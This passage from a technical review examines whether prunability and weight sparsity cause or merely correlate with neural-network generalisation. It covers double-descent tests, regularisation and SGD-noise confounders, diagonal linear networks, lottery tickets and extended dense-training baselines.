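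Kuhn and colleagues also illustrate the difference with residual networks (ResNets, which add shortcuts between layers) of increasing width, trained on CIFAR-10. As the networks widened, test error fell and the number of weights kept after pruning rose, but the fraction kept fell. This is a problem for the classical argument that networks with fewer weights are less complex and so generalise better. The compression bounds of Zhou and colleagues have the same weakness, because the compressed size also grows with the size of the original network.

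Using the fraction of weights kept avoids the wrong prediction, but partly because dividing by the total number of weights gives wider networks a lower value. Suppose a task needs about 100,000 weights regardless of the network's width. The fraction kept is then 50% in a network of 200,000 weights and 5% in one of two million. If wider networks also generalise better for some unrelated reason, the fraction will predict generalisation because it reflects width.

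### The double-descent test

Kuhn and colleagues used double descent to test whether prunability does more than reflect a network's size. In double descent, test error falls, rises and falls again as networks get wider, so a measure that only rises or only falls with width cannot track it. They trained convolutional networks of 32 widths on CIFAR-100, with five random starts per width, and correlated several measures with test loss and test error instead of the generalisation gap. They repeated the test with ResNet-18.

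| Measure | Test loss, convolutional | Test error, convolutional | Test loss, ResNet-18 | Test error, ResNet-18 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prunability | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| Random perturbation | 0.14 | −0.22 | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| Effective dimensionality | −0.02 | −0.08 | 0.13 | 0.51 |
| Margins | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Frobenius norm | 0.10 | −0.54 | −0.45 | −0.92 |
| Summed training loss (sign reversed) | −0.29 | −0.94 | −0.47 | −0.94 |

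(Effective dimensionality is the share of directions in which the training loss curves steeply.)

In the convolutional networks, prunability correlated positively with test loss and predicted it better than the other measures, though the correlation was modest (τ = 0.36). This is the best evidence that prunability reflects something beyond size, because all the networks shared one training recipe. The correlation with test error was weaker (τ = 0.13). The two correlations can differ because loss also depends on confidence. A network that grows more certain of its wrong answers has a higher loss but the same error.

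The 0.76 for ResNet-18 looks much stronger, but test error was easier to predict for these networks. The summed training loss and the Frobenius norm both have correlations with test error stronger than −0.9. Only width varied in the networks' design, so test error probably fell fairly steadily as they widened. Many quantities that change with width would then predict it well, and random perturbation scored almost the same as prunability.

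The summed training loss also shows how much a correlation can depend on the collection of networks. Networks that fitted the data slowly had smaller generalisation gaps among the 324 networks, but higher test error here. The two comparisons used different targets, but anyone who had taken the first correlation as a general rule would have ranked these networks in almost exactly the reverse order.

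### Prunability and flatness

Researchers have long suspected that networks generalise better if they settle in a flat region of the training loss, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss. Pruning also changes the weights, so prunability might be another way to measure flatness. Kuhn and colleagues found that prunability shared more conditional mutual information with the random perturbation measure (0.045) than with any other measure they compared. The next highest value was 0.012, for margins.

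They then altered the same weights either by deleting them or by adding random noise of the same total size. Deletion generally raised the training loss more, but in ResNet-18 it sometimes lowered the test loss, which noise never did. They suspect this is why prunability predicts generalisation better than random perturbation does. Results from a second network support this less, since pruning never improved its test loss. Moderate pruning did less harm than equally large noise, but heavy pruning did more.

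A newer study, *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), suggests another possible reason. The researchers pair measures of sharpness, the opposite of flatness, with measures of complexity. When one network is both less sharp and less complex than another, they count how often it still has the larger generalisation gap. Guessing would give about 50%. For ResNet-18 without batch normalisation, with the size of the weights as the measure of complexity, the figure was 49.5% when they measured sharpness with infinitesimal changes to the weights, and 3.4% when they used random changes of about half of each weight's size. Pruning changes each deleted weight by its full size, so prunability may benefit from measuring the loss far from the trained weights. Cheng and colleagues did not test this, as prunability is not among their eight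 measures.

### Harder tests of such measures

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, 2020) object to averaging scores because a good average can hide complete failures. They argue that a measure meant to explain generalisation should work in every setting studied. They compared pairs of configurations that differed in one respect, such as depth or training set size, and trained ten copies of each configuration. For each pair, they calculated how often a measure predicted the wrong direction of change, then took the worst case.

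Each of their 24 measures was wrong every time for at least one pair of configurations. They also discarded comparisons in which the difference in generalisation was too small to distinguish from noise, which left only 328 of the 4,000 comparisons between widths. Kuhn and colleagues applied no such filter and had two copies of each configuration, so their results for width could be quite different under this method.

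Dziugaite and colleagues accept that a measure can be useful without causing generalisation. Their example is a linear classifier trained to separate two classes by the widest possible margin. The size of its weights gives a valid bound on its error, yet rescaling the weights after training does not change its predictions. Weight size predicts the error because both depend on the data and the training method. Prunability could be useful in the same way, but only for networks trained similarly to those researchers tested it on.

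Complexity measures can also fail when training changes slightly. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained ResNet-50 on Fashion-MNIST with two optimisers, the algorithms that update the weights. Switching from SGD with momentum to Adam at the same learning rate reduced the path norm, a common measure of complexity, from around 100,000 to around 0.1, but barely changed test error. They also found that such measures can keep changing long after a network has classified every training example correctly.

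For a related reason, continued training could change a network's prunability while its answers stay the same. The tolerance for pruning is 10% of the training loss, which usually keeps falling after the network has stopped making errors on the training data. As the loss falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the increase allowed from pruning shrinks from 0.001 to 0.00001.

Zhang and Louis also examined the compression bounds of Lotfi and colleagues, which are based on an idea similar to prunability. The bounds tracked the test error, but mainly because compression raised the training error, which is part of the bound. On both CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the bounds' complexity term stayed almost flat as the training set grew, so compressibility in this sense did not reflect the improvement that more data brings.

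### Has anyone repeated the test?

Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of the prunability result. Recent work on generalisation measures concentrates on sharpness, norms and PAC-Bayes bounds. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026), for example, benchmarks such measures on test data that differ systematically from the training data. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) proposes a new measure and again evaluates it by Kendall's τ with the generalisation gap. The reported correlations use whichever value of the measure's adjustable parameter gave the highest τ, which inflates them.

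Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that a replication should cover more than one architecture. Within each of four architectures trained on CIFAR-10, a measure combining the size of the weights with sharpness measured at a distance put networks in the wrong order in at most 6% of cases. When they pooled the architectures, the figure rose to about 30%, but it was only about 2% when they used the size of the network's outputs instead of the size of the weights. Pooling can therefore hide a relationship as well as exaggerate one. Prunability might also predict generalisation less well across pooled architectures because, like the size of the weights, it depends on how a network is parameterised.

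Honegger and colleagues' collection of 33,920 small networks and their pruned versions is large enough for a better test, but they used it to study a different question. They removed a fixed share of the weights, retrained for 15 epochs, and compared test accuracy before and after. At 80% sparsity, τ between the two accuracies ranged from 0.53 to 0.92 across their datasets. So the most accurate networks usually remained the most accurate, but they may not have lost the least accuracy. If one network drops from 90% to 84% and another from 80% to 79%, their order is unchanged although the better network lost more.

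Comparisons across tasks can't replace comparisons within a single task. In *Understanding Generalization, Robustness, and Interpretability in Low-Capacity Neural Networks*, heavy pruning hurt networks that tell 4 from 9 slightly more than networks that tell 0 from 1, which is also the easier task to generalise on. Pooling the two tasks would make prunability look predictive because task difficulty affects both prunability and generalisation. The random-label experiment of Zhou and colleagues also fits the claim that more prunable networks generalise better, but Jiang and colleagues caution that conclusions from artificially altered datasets may not carry over to ordinary ones.

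No one seems to have tested whether prunability predicts generalisation in language models. The link between sharpness and generalisation is better studied, but *Efficiently Seeking Flat Minima for Better Generalization in Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) notes that researchers have barely discussed it for LoRA, a popular way to adapt a language model by training small added matrices while leaving the original weights fixed.

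## Could training noise or regularisation explain both?

Among the networks that Kuhn and colleagues trained, prunability tracked the generalisation gap closely only when the dropout rate varied, so dropout may be a common cause of both. More prunable networks would then generalise better on average even if prunability had no effect on generalisation. Weight penalties, mini-batch noise, the learning rate and other training choices could also be common causes.

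### Confounders and mediators

A training choice, such as adding noise or regularisation, is a confounder if it affects both sparsity and generalisation but neither of those affects the other. If the training choice instead improves generalisation by changing sparsity, then sparsity is a mediator.

Under both diagrams, sparsity and generalisation should correlate across networks trained in different ways. The diagrams differ in what should happen if a researcher keeps weights from going to zero during noisy training. This would not make the network any worse on new data if noise is only a confounder, but it would remove the benefit of the noise if sparsity is the mediator.

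A training method can also raise both sparsity and accuracy. In *Hyperbolic Aware Minimization*, Jacobs, Gadhikar and colleagues (2025) follow each ordinary update with a step that multiplies every weight w by exp(−η(α sign(w)g + β)), where η is the learning rate, g is the slope of the loss, and α and β are constants. They say accuracy improves because weights with the wrong sign cross zero more easily and because training favours mildly sparse solutions. Networks trained with this step would therefore be both sparser and more accurate than networks trained without it, even if the sparsity contributed little or nothing to the accuracy.

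Comparing only networks with the same dropout rate removes confounding by dropout, but it can also hide an effect that dropout has through prunability. If the dropout rate exactly determined a network's prunability, measuring prunability would not improve predictions of generalisation once the rate was known, even if dropout improved generalisation only by making networks more prunable. The low conditional score that Kuhn and colleagues report therefore weakens the case for a causal effect of prunability but does not rule one out.

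### How L2 and L1 penalties shrink a weight

With penalty strength λ, one step of gradient descent changes a weight as follows:

- L2: w ← w − η(g + 2λw) = (1 − 2ηλ)w − ηg
- L1: w ← w − ηg − ηλ sign(w)

If the gradient of the data loss is zero (g = 0), the L2 rule multiplies the weight by 1 − 2ηλ at every step. After t steps the weight is w₀(1 − 2ηλ)ᵗ, which keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. The L1 rule moves the weight towards zero by a constant ηλ at each step, so it gets there in about |w₀|/(ηλ) steps, but it usually steps over zero and then oscillates. Soft thresholding modifies the L1 rule so that the weight stops at zero. It computes v = w − ηg and then sets w to sign(v) × max(|v| − ηλ, 0), which is exactly zero whenever |v| is at most ηλ.

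When the data do exert a pull, the penalties also settle in different places. Suppose the unpenalised loss is ½h(w − a)², where a is the value that fits the training data best and h is the curvature. The minimum is then at

- L2: w = ha / (h + 2λ)
- L1: w = sign(a) × max(|a| − λ/h, 0).

With h = 1 and λ = 0.1, L2 shrinks a weight of 0.05 to 0.042 and a weight of 1 to 0.83. L1 sets the small weight to exactly zero and shrinks the large one to 0.9. To find out whether a fall in test error came from the zeros or from shrinking the large weights, a researcher could keep the zeros, switch off the penalty and retrain the remaining weights. Any improvement that came from the shrinking should then disappear.

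L2 can favour sparsity too, depending on how the network is built. Kolb, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Weight Factorization*, write each weight as a product w = ab and apply the L2 penalty to a and b. Since

(λ/2)(a² + b²) ≥ λ|ab| = λ|w|,

with equality when a and b have the same size, the cheapest way to represent w costs exactly as much as an L1 penalty on w. With D factors the cost becomes λ|w|^(2/D), which is harder on small weights. The same arithmetic applies to a ReLU unit with one incoming and one outgoing weight, because its contribution depends only on their product. Ordinary weight decay can therefore push a whole unit towards zero, although it only shrinks a weight that acts alone.

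Kolb and colleagues compared this method with SGD using a plain L1 penalty, training LeNet-300-100, a small fully connected network, on Fashion-MNIST. Even after magnitude pruning removed the small weights, the plain L1 network needed twice as many weights as the network trained with this method to keep 80% test accuracy. Two methods with formally the same penalty can thus produce quite different sparsity.

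### What dropout trains a network to survive

For a linear neuron, simple algebra gives the effect of dropout. Suppose training drops each input with probability p and divides the remaining inputs by 1 − p to keep the average output the same. The expected squared error on an example is then

(y − Σwᵢxᵢ)² + (p / (1 − p)) Σwᵢ²xᵢ².

The second term is an L2 penalty that is stronger for weights on inputs with large values. It may narrow the generalisation gap as weight decay does. It also measures how much the output varies when inputs are dropped at random, so training with dropout directly penalises sensitivity to random deletions.

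But a network can tolerate deletions without being sparse. Suppose ten inputs all equal 1 and the correct output is 1. One solution has a single weight of 1 and nine zeros, while another has ten weights of 0.1. At p = 0.5 the dropout penalty is 1 for the sparse solution and 0.1 for the spread-out one, so dropout favours the network with no zeros.

The spread-out solution also has a lower average error after random pruning. If a researcher deletes five of the ten weights at random, its output falls to 0.5 and its squared error is 0.25. The sparse solution loses its only nonzero weight half the time, so its average squared error is 0.5. With magnitude pruning, however, the sparse solution can lose nine weights without any error, while the spread-out one gets worse with every deletion. The algebra therefore explains why dropout might help a network survive random pruning, but not why the networks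 of Kuhn and colleagues also tolerated magnitude pruning. Their networks had many layers, and dropout may affect those differently.

### Stochastic collapse

Mini-batch noise can also simplify a network. *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) starts from the fact that SGD cannot leave certain settings of the weights. If a neuron's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights are zero, and its activation function maps zero to zero, their gradients are also zero, so they stay at zero. Two neurons in the same layer with the same incoming weights, outgoing weights and biases get the same updates, so they stay identical.

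Noise can draw a network into these traps because the noise gets weaker as the weights approach them. Suppose each step multiplies a weight by 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability. The average factor is 1, but one step of each kind multiplies the weight by 0.75, and ten of each leave only 5.6% of it. In continuous time, if the gradient makes a weight grow at rate μ and the noise has relative strength ζ, the logarithm of the weight drifts at μ − ζ²/2. The weight collapses to zero when μ is below ζ²/2, even though the gradient is pushing it away from zero. In SGD, the noise variance is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size.

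Chen and colleagues looked for collapse in VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, after replacing ReLU with a smoother function. Several layers contained large groups of nearly identical neurons. Higher learning rates usually left fewer independent neurons, but changing the batch size had complicated effects that the simple ratio did not predict.

They also kept the learning rate at 0.1 for different lengths of time before dropping it to 0.01. Training loss and test accuracy had levelled off by 10,000 steps, yet networks with a later drop ended up with higher test accuracy and fewer independent neurons. This fits the idea that noise helps by simplifying the network. But the longer phase at a high learning rate could also have caused both effects separately, since it changes much else about the network. A count of near-zero weights could miss this simplification, because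 identical neurons need not have any small weights.

The argument that collapse improves generalisation comes from a model in which one linear network learns from noisy examples produced by another. The data contain patterns of different strengths, and the weakest are mostly noise. A pattern of strength s collapses when s < ηζ²/2, so the network learns only the stronger patterns. In this model, simplification does mediate the improvement in generalisation, but it reduces patterns spread across many weights to zero, rather than individual weights.

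The result depends on how theorists model the noise. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, find that noise changes how long a deep linear network takes to learn each pattern but not the order in which it learns them. Without label noise, training ends at the same solution as it would without mini-batch noise. Their results probably differ from those of Chen and colleagues because their noise dies away once the network has learned a pattern, whereas the noise in Chen and colleagues' model persists.

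Corlouer and colleagues also cite experiments on convolutional networks and transformers that saw fresh data in every batch. Switching from high to low noise partway through training led to the same solution as low noise throughout. Mini-batch noise may therefore matter little for models that see each example only once.

### Diagonal linear networks

The clearest case of noise producing sparsity is a model simple enough to solve. A diagonal linear network predicts Σβᵢxᵢ, like ordinary linear regression, but builds each coefficient from two weights:

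βᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ².

Both weights start at a small positive value α, so every coefficient starts at zero. There are more coefficients than training examples, so many settings fit the data perfectly, and the training method determines which one the network reaches.

The gradient for uᵢ is proportional to uᵢ, so each update multiplies the weight by a factor. Weights that get a stronger push grow exponentially faster, and with a small α they can fit the data before the others have moved far from their starting values.

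If the only training example has inputs 2 and 1 and a target of 2, any solution must satisfy 2β₁ + β₂ = 2. Training with very small steps gives βᵢ = 2α² sinh(2Gxᵢ), where α is the starting scale and G grows until the prediction is correct. Which solution training reaches therefore depends on α.

| Starting scale α | β₁ | β₂ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.01 |

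All three solutions have zero training loss. With no explicit penalty, a large α gives nearly the solution with the smallest sum of squares, (0.8, 0.4), and a small α gives nearly the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, (1, 0). The sparsity is in the coefficients, not the weights, because βᵢ is zero whenever uᵢ and vᵢ are equal, even if both are nonzero.

Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2021), in *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*, prove that noise has the same effect as a smaller starting scale. They model SGD in continuous time and show that, with high probability and a small enough step size γ, it reaches the solution that noiseless training would reach from

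α∞,ᵢ = α exp(−2γcᵢ ∫L dt),

where cᵢ is the average squared value of input i and ∫L dt is the training loss added up over the whole run. The more slowly the loss falls, the larger the integral, the smaller the effective starting scale and the sparser the solution. Adding random errors to the labels during training strengthens the effect, although too much of it can stop the network from converging.

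Pesme and colleagues generated 40 examples with 100 inputs each, only five of which affected the output. SGD generalised better than gradient descent from the same starting point. They then computed α∞ from the SGD run and started a new gradient descent run from it. This run reached approximately the same solution as SGD without any mini-batch noise. Generalisation evidently depended on the solution that training reached, whether noise or a small starting scale led there.

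Sparsity is a mediator here, but the experimenters had made the true solution sparse. Noise that favours sparse solutions helps only if a sparse solution is close to the true one. In the two-input example, if the true coefficients were 0.8 and 0.4, the network with the large starting scale would generalise best.

Several papers from 2026 extend this theory. *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* proves that deep diagonal networks started extremely close to zero minimise a modified L1 norm. In *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks*, Bartolomaeus and Rauhut (2026) study discrete gradient steps instead of continuous time. They show that these steps, with or without mini-batch noise, act like a shift in the starting point, and that for full-batch training the shift is at most proportional to the largest step size.

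Larger steps can lead to sparser or denser solutions. *Mind the Drift* (Sanyal, Jacobs and Burkholz, 2026) separates two effects that depend on z, the learning rate times the gradient for a coefficient. The Gain adds roughly z² per step. It tends to build up fastest on the coefficients that the sparse solution needs, which makes that solution harder to reach and favours a denser one. The Drift adds roughly 2z³/3. It builds up early, while the gradients keep the same sign, and mostly cancels once training starts to oscillate. Depending on its direction, it can restore the sparse solution or make it even harder to reach. In one of the paper's small examples, a learning rate of 0.3 gave a sparser solution than 0.4.

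Mini-batch noise also changes the effect of the learning rate. *High-dimensional Limit of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* (García Malaxechebarría, Paquette and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier theory in which large steps help SGD but harm full-batch gradient descent when the true solution is sparse. So even in this simple model, a higher learning rate does not always mean more sparsity.

### Noisy inputs and sparse activations

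Noise can also make activations sparse, which is easy to mistake for weight sparsity. In *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) trained a network with one hidden layer of 10,000 ReLU neurons to reconstruct CIFAR-10 image data from inputs with added random noise. The more noise they added, the fewer neurons responded to any given image, though no neuron was permanently off.

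The ReLU function causes this because a neuron well below its threshold outputs zero whether or not its input contains noise. Switching neurons off therefore protects the reconstruction from that noise. The neurons learned negative biases that kept them off by default, and each responded only to a distinctive pattern.

None of this requires any weight to be zero. A neuron with two weights of 0.5 and a bias of −1 stays off unless its inputs add up to more than 2. A neuron with only one non-zero weight out of a thousand can still respond to every image. Bricken and colleagues say that weight sparsity can contribute to activation sparsity but is fundamentally different from it.

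Input noise can still increase the number of near-zero weights by shrinking weights. For one linear weight w, adding noise of variance σ² to the input raises the expected squared error by σ²w², which is an L2 penalty. In the experiment, the noisiest networks' activations became sparse only after their weights had shrunk and their biases had become negative enough. A researcher comparing networks trained with different amounts of input noise might therefore find sparser activations, more near-zero weights and better generalisation together because the noise caused all three.

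In *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features*, Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues (2022) found that large steps led SGD to sparser representations without any explicit penalty, and that the effect grew the longer training kept the steps large. The same caution applies here, because a network can have sparse features without having sparse weights.

### Other settings that change both

Training length and batch size can change a sparsity count through weight decay alone. Suppose a weight starts at 0.05 and the data loss has zero gradient with respect to it. With a learning rate of 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, each step multiplies the weight by 0.9999.

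| Batch size | Epochs | Steps | Final weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 20 | 10,000 | 0.018 |
| 50 | 20 | 20,000 | 0.007 |
| 100 | 100 | 50,000 | 0.0003 |

The table assumes 50,000 training examples. At a cut-off of 0.01, the weight counts as zero in the last two rows but not in the first. Halving the batch size or training for longer can also change the test error for unrelated reasons, such as the amount of gradient noise or how closely the network fits its training data.

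The starting scale of the weights affects their final scale in the same way. If the data don't affect a weight, doubling its starting size doubles its final size. A network with large starting weights can also fit its data while barely changing those weights, which affects what it learns. A correlation between sparsity and generalisation across networks with different starting scales could therefore reflect either effect.

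### A test that would separate the explanations

A fair test has to change sparsity while leaving the rest of training alone:

1. Train a dense network partway and save several copies.
2. Hold a chosen share of the weights at zero in one copy and leave another dense.
3. Give both copies the same remaining training, with the same learning rates, penalties, dropout and order of examples.
4. Compare their test errors at the same training loss and the same overall weight size.
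5. Repeat with many random starts and several levels of sparsity.

Setting weights to zero also disturbs the network, so a further copy should get a disturbance of the same size that creates no zeros.

An experiment comparing sparse and dense networks cannot match both the norm and the size of the individual weights, so it is best to run one version that matches each. For example, a hundred weights of 0.1 have a norm of 1. If only ten remain, each must grow to 0.32 to keep the norm at 1, and if they stay at 0.1 the norm falls to 0.32. In layers followed by normalisation, rescaling the weights can equalise the norms without changing the function, so matching norms there controls for little.

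The number of random starts matters because the effect may be small. Suppose test error varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points and the true effect of sparsity is 0.1 points. Detecting it with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance level takes about 63 networks in each group. With pairs of copies from the same checkpoint, about 13 pairs are enough if the test errors within pairs correlate at 0.8.

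If the sparse copies do better, sparsity itself helps under that recipe; otherwise, the recipe more likely explains any correlation. Testing for mediation also requires comparing networks trained with and without noise. If noise works through sparsity, imposing the same sparsity on the noiseless networks should reproduce most of the benefit of noise. Pesme and colleagues did something similar in a toy model with their restart experiment, but they changed the starting scale rather than imposing zeros.

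Kolb and colleagues come close to the matched comparison in a real network. They trained LeNet-300-100 with each weight split into four factors and varied the learning rate. At too small a rate, the network did not become sparse at all, but it generalised as well as a 99.4% sparse network trained at a higher rate. Because the learning rates differed, harm from the higher rate could have cancelled out a benefit from sparsity. Unless that happened, removing almost all of the weights made no difference to generalisation in this network.

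They also found that sparsity and generalisation can appear at different times. With a constant high learning rate, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with the same kind of factors became sparse but did not generalise. When they lowered the rate in steps, sparsity emerged while the rate was high, and generalisation improved after it dropped. Sparsity alone was therefore not enough for good generalisation, although it might still have helped once the learning rate was low.

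## When pruning helps, is the removal of weights the reason?

The extra training that usually follows pruning could lower test error by itself, and so could the disturbance from each pruning step. To find out what removing weights contributes, researchers need comparison networks that get the extra training or the disturbance but end up with all their weights.

### Iterative magnitude pruning

Most of this research uses iterative magnitude pruning, which alternates magnitude pruning with retraining. Each round typically removes 20% of the remaining weights, so 0.8ⁿ of the original weights are left after n rounds, or about 11% after ten rounds and 0.9% after 21.

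*Comparing Rewinding and Fine-tuning in Neural Network Pruning* (Renda, Frankle and Carbin, 2020) compares three ways to retrain a pruned network. Fine-tuning continues from the final weights at a small, fixed learning rate. Weight rewinding resets the surviving weights to their values from earlier in training and replays the learning-rate schedule from that point. Learning-rate rewinding keeps the final weights and replays only the schedule. After a single round of modest pruning, learning-rate rewinding usually left the network more accurate than the unpruned original, while the other two methods only matched the original's accuracy. The three methods were compared at equal sparsity, so learning-rate rewinding's advantage over the other two came from how the networks were retrained.

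Learning-rate rewinding also adds a great deal of training. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Jin and colleagues, the first run takes 160 epochs and each further round takes 150. A network pruned to 0.9% of its weights has trained for 3,310 epochs, about twenty times as long as the dense network it started from.

### Winning tickets

In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) reset the weights that survived pruning to their random starting values. They hypothesised that a dense network contains a much smaller subnetwork that can match its test accuracy when trained alone from the same starting values, in no more steps. They call such a subnetwork a winning ticket.

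Many tickets were more accurate on test data than the original network. On handwritten digits, LeNet-300-100 gained a little over 0.3 percentage points of test accuracy with 13.5% of its weights left, and fell back to its original accuracy at 3.6%. Three small convolutional networks gained between 3.3 and 3.5 points on CIFAR-10. Nearly all the networks eventually fitted every training example, so the tickets' higher test accuracy also meant a smaller generalisation gap. Frankle and Carbin explain the rise and fall in accuracy much as Le Cun and colleagues would have in 1989, by suggesting that the full network may be too complex and the most heavily pruned one too simple.

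A ticket's final training run is no longer than the original network's, so extra training of the surviving weights cannot explain these gains. Removal alone does not explain all of them either. When Frankle and Carbin kept each ticket's pattern of zeros but drew new random starting weights, LeNet's accuracy fell below the original network's with 21% of its weights left. Tickets with their original starting weights did not fall below it until 2.9%. Two of the convolutional networks still improved at moderate sparsity with new starting weights, so the smaller structure alone may have helped them.

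The gains were harder to get in deeper networks with standard regularisation. At the usual learning rate, the method produced no winning tickets in VGG-19 or ResNet-18. At a lower rate, the best pruned ResNet-18 reached 89.5%, one percentage point below the dense network trained at the usual rate. Raising the learning rate gradually at the start of training closed that gap, and in VGG-19 it produced tickets that beat the dense network. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) extended the method to much larger networks by rewinding the weights to their values from early in training instead of their initial values.

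Rewinding doesn't erase everything the dense network learned, because the pattern of zeros comes from its trained weights. In *Towards Understanding Iterative Magnitude Pruning*, Maene, Li and Moens (2021) found evidence that tickets retrain to the same regions of the loss landscape as before, and concluded that existing tickets could not have been found without first training the dense network. A ticket is so dependent on that training that it is a poor example of what a small network can do without a large one.

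### Pruning as a disturbance

Bartoldson, Morcos and colleagues (2019), in *The Generalization-Stability Tradeoff In Neural Network Pruning*, held the length of training fixed. Every network in their main experiments trained for 325 epochs, and they pruned some of them along the way. They removed whole filters, the groups of weights with which a convolutional network detects one pattern, and measured how much each cut hurt:

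instability = (test accuracy just before the cut − test accuracy just after it) / test accuracy just before it.

If accuracy drops from 80% to 60%, the instability is 25%. Stability is one minus this figure.

In one study, researchers trained VGG11 and ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, ten times for each pruning method, and removed 42% of the weights from VGG11 and 46% from ResNet18. The methods differed in whether they removed the smallest or largest filters, and in whether they did so in many small steps or a few large ones. Networks that lost more accuracy during pruning tended to have higher test accuracy at the end. The correlation between average stability (how well accuracy held up during pruning) and final accuracy was −0.73 for VGG11 and −0.43 for ResNet18. Within each architecture, every method removed the same number of weights from each layer, so the number of weights cannot explain the differences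 in final accuracy.

For ResNet18, they also tried removing more:

| Filters removed | Share of weights removed | Average stability | Final test accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smallest, light cuts | 46% | 99.96% | 87.65% |
| Smallest, light cuts | 59% | 99.94% | 87.52% |
| Smallest, heavy cuts | 46% | 99.47% | 87.72% |
| Smallest, heavy cuts | 59% | 98.91% | 87.95% |
| Largest, heavy cuts | 46% | 98.90% | 88.03% |
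| Largest, heavy cuts | 59% | 98.14% | 87.48% |

The two best results have almost the same stability, although one network lost its smallest filters and the other its largest. Disruption beyond that level did harm. But the differences are small, and each row for 59% is based on only three runs.

Bartoldson and colleagues tested whether pruned weights have to stay removed for pruning to help. They set the largest filters of VGG11 to zero on the usual pruning schedule, held them there for 1, 50 or 1,105 training batches, and then allowed them to learn again. Networks whose filters were held at zero for 50 batches, about an eighth of an epoch, finished with about the same test accuracy as networks whose filters were removed permanently.

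This result would mean little if the returned filters had stayed useless. But deleting them at the end of training markedly reduced accuracy, so the network had come to rely on them again. The exception was the 1,105-batch version, in which the filters apparently never recovered. In a second version, the filters returned with their old values instead of starting from zero. The benefit was again similar, provided the filters had been removed for long enough, and the network again depended on them.

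Their explanation is that pruning acts like noise. DropConnect, a relative of dropout, multiplies each weight by a random number that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Pruning is equivalent to permanently setting p = 0 for the chosen weights. In both cases, the remaining weights have to produce correct answers from disrupted activations, which may make the network less dependent on any one feature. Adding Gaussian noise to the same filters for 1,105 batches, without zeroing any weights, also raised accuracy substantially.

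They suspect that the noise works by steering training towards flat regions of the loss. Across pruning methods in VGG11, less stable pruning correlated with flatter solutions, which correlated with higher test accuracy. But flatness might be a side effect of the noise rather than the reason it helps.

The benefit also depends on how the network is trained. Bartoldson and colleagues left weight decay and data augmentation out of their main experiments to make any effect of pruning easier to see. When they put both back, the pruned networks no longer beat the unpruned ones on average. With a gentler pruning schedule, ResNet18 reached 94.41% accuracy, compared with 94.35% without pruning. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 73.41% with the largest filters pruned and 73.28% without pruning, too small a difference to be reliable with three runs of each.

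### Dense networks with the same extra training

Jin and colleagues tested the other possible explanation, longer training. They used learning-rate rewinding on five architectures and ran every experiment with three random seeds. They count two results as different when the average difference between runs is at least one standard deviation from zero, a fairly lenient rule.

For each pruned network, they trained two kinds of dense network. The first kept all its weights but trained for the same number of steps as the full pruning procedure, with the same repeated learning-rate schedule, which they call extended dense training. The second was narrower from the start, with fewer channels or neurons per layer, and trained for the ordinary length of time. The table gives test errors on the original datasets, with the best sparsity, training length or width chosen on separate validation data.

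| Network and data | Dense | Dense, extended training | Narrower dense | Pruned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LeNet, MNIST | 2.1% | 1.8% | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 8.2% | 7.6% | 8.4% | 7.7% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 6.6% | 6.0% | 6.7% | 5.9% |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-100 | 30.3% | 29.0% | 30.4% | 29.9% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | not tabulated | 23.4% | 23.9% | 23.4% |

Pruning lowered test error in the four networks for which the table gives a dense baseline, but extended dense training did as well as pruning or better on all five networks. For VGG-16, the two methods gave indistinguishable results at every sparsity up to about 99%. The narrower networks did worse than the pruned ones on four of the five benchmarks, and they did no better than the ordinary dense networks except on MNIST. Reducing the number of weights without adding training lowered test error very little.

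Jin and colleagues attribute the gain on these datasets to what they call better training. At the sparsity with the lowest validation error, the pruned network fitted its training data at least as well as the dense network did, whereas a regulariser normally worsens that fit. The improvement was concentrated on unusual examples. Jin and colleagues scored each example by how far the network's prediction was from the label early in training, since examples with a large early error tend to have the most influence on what a network learns. The loss on the highest-scoring fifth changed 3.5 to 71 times as much as the loss on the rest.

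The training examples that benefit most from pruning matter for generalisation. On four of the benchmarks, leaving out the fifth of the training set that benefited most raised a dense network's test error by 0.3 to 0.8 points more than leaving out a random fifth. Training the dense network for longer also lowered the loss on nearly all groups of examples.

A dense network can get the same result by training longer, so removing weights isn't necessary, but it may still contribute. Weight rewinding returns the surviving weights to their early values after each round of pruning, so the final pruned network has trained for about as long as the ordinary dense one. In that comparison, the pruned VGG-16 had 6.2% error against 6.6% for the dense network, while ResNet-20 and ResNet-32 showed no clear gain. Something about the chosen subnetwork evidently helped VGG-16, though training the dense network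 for longer helped slightly more.

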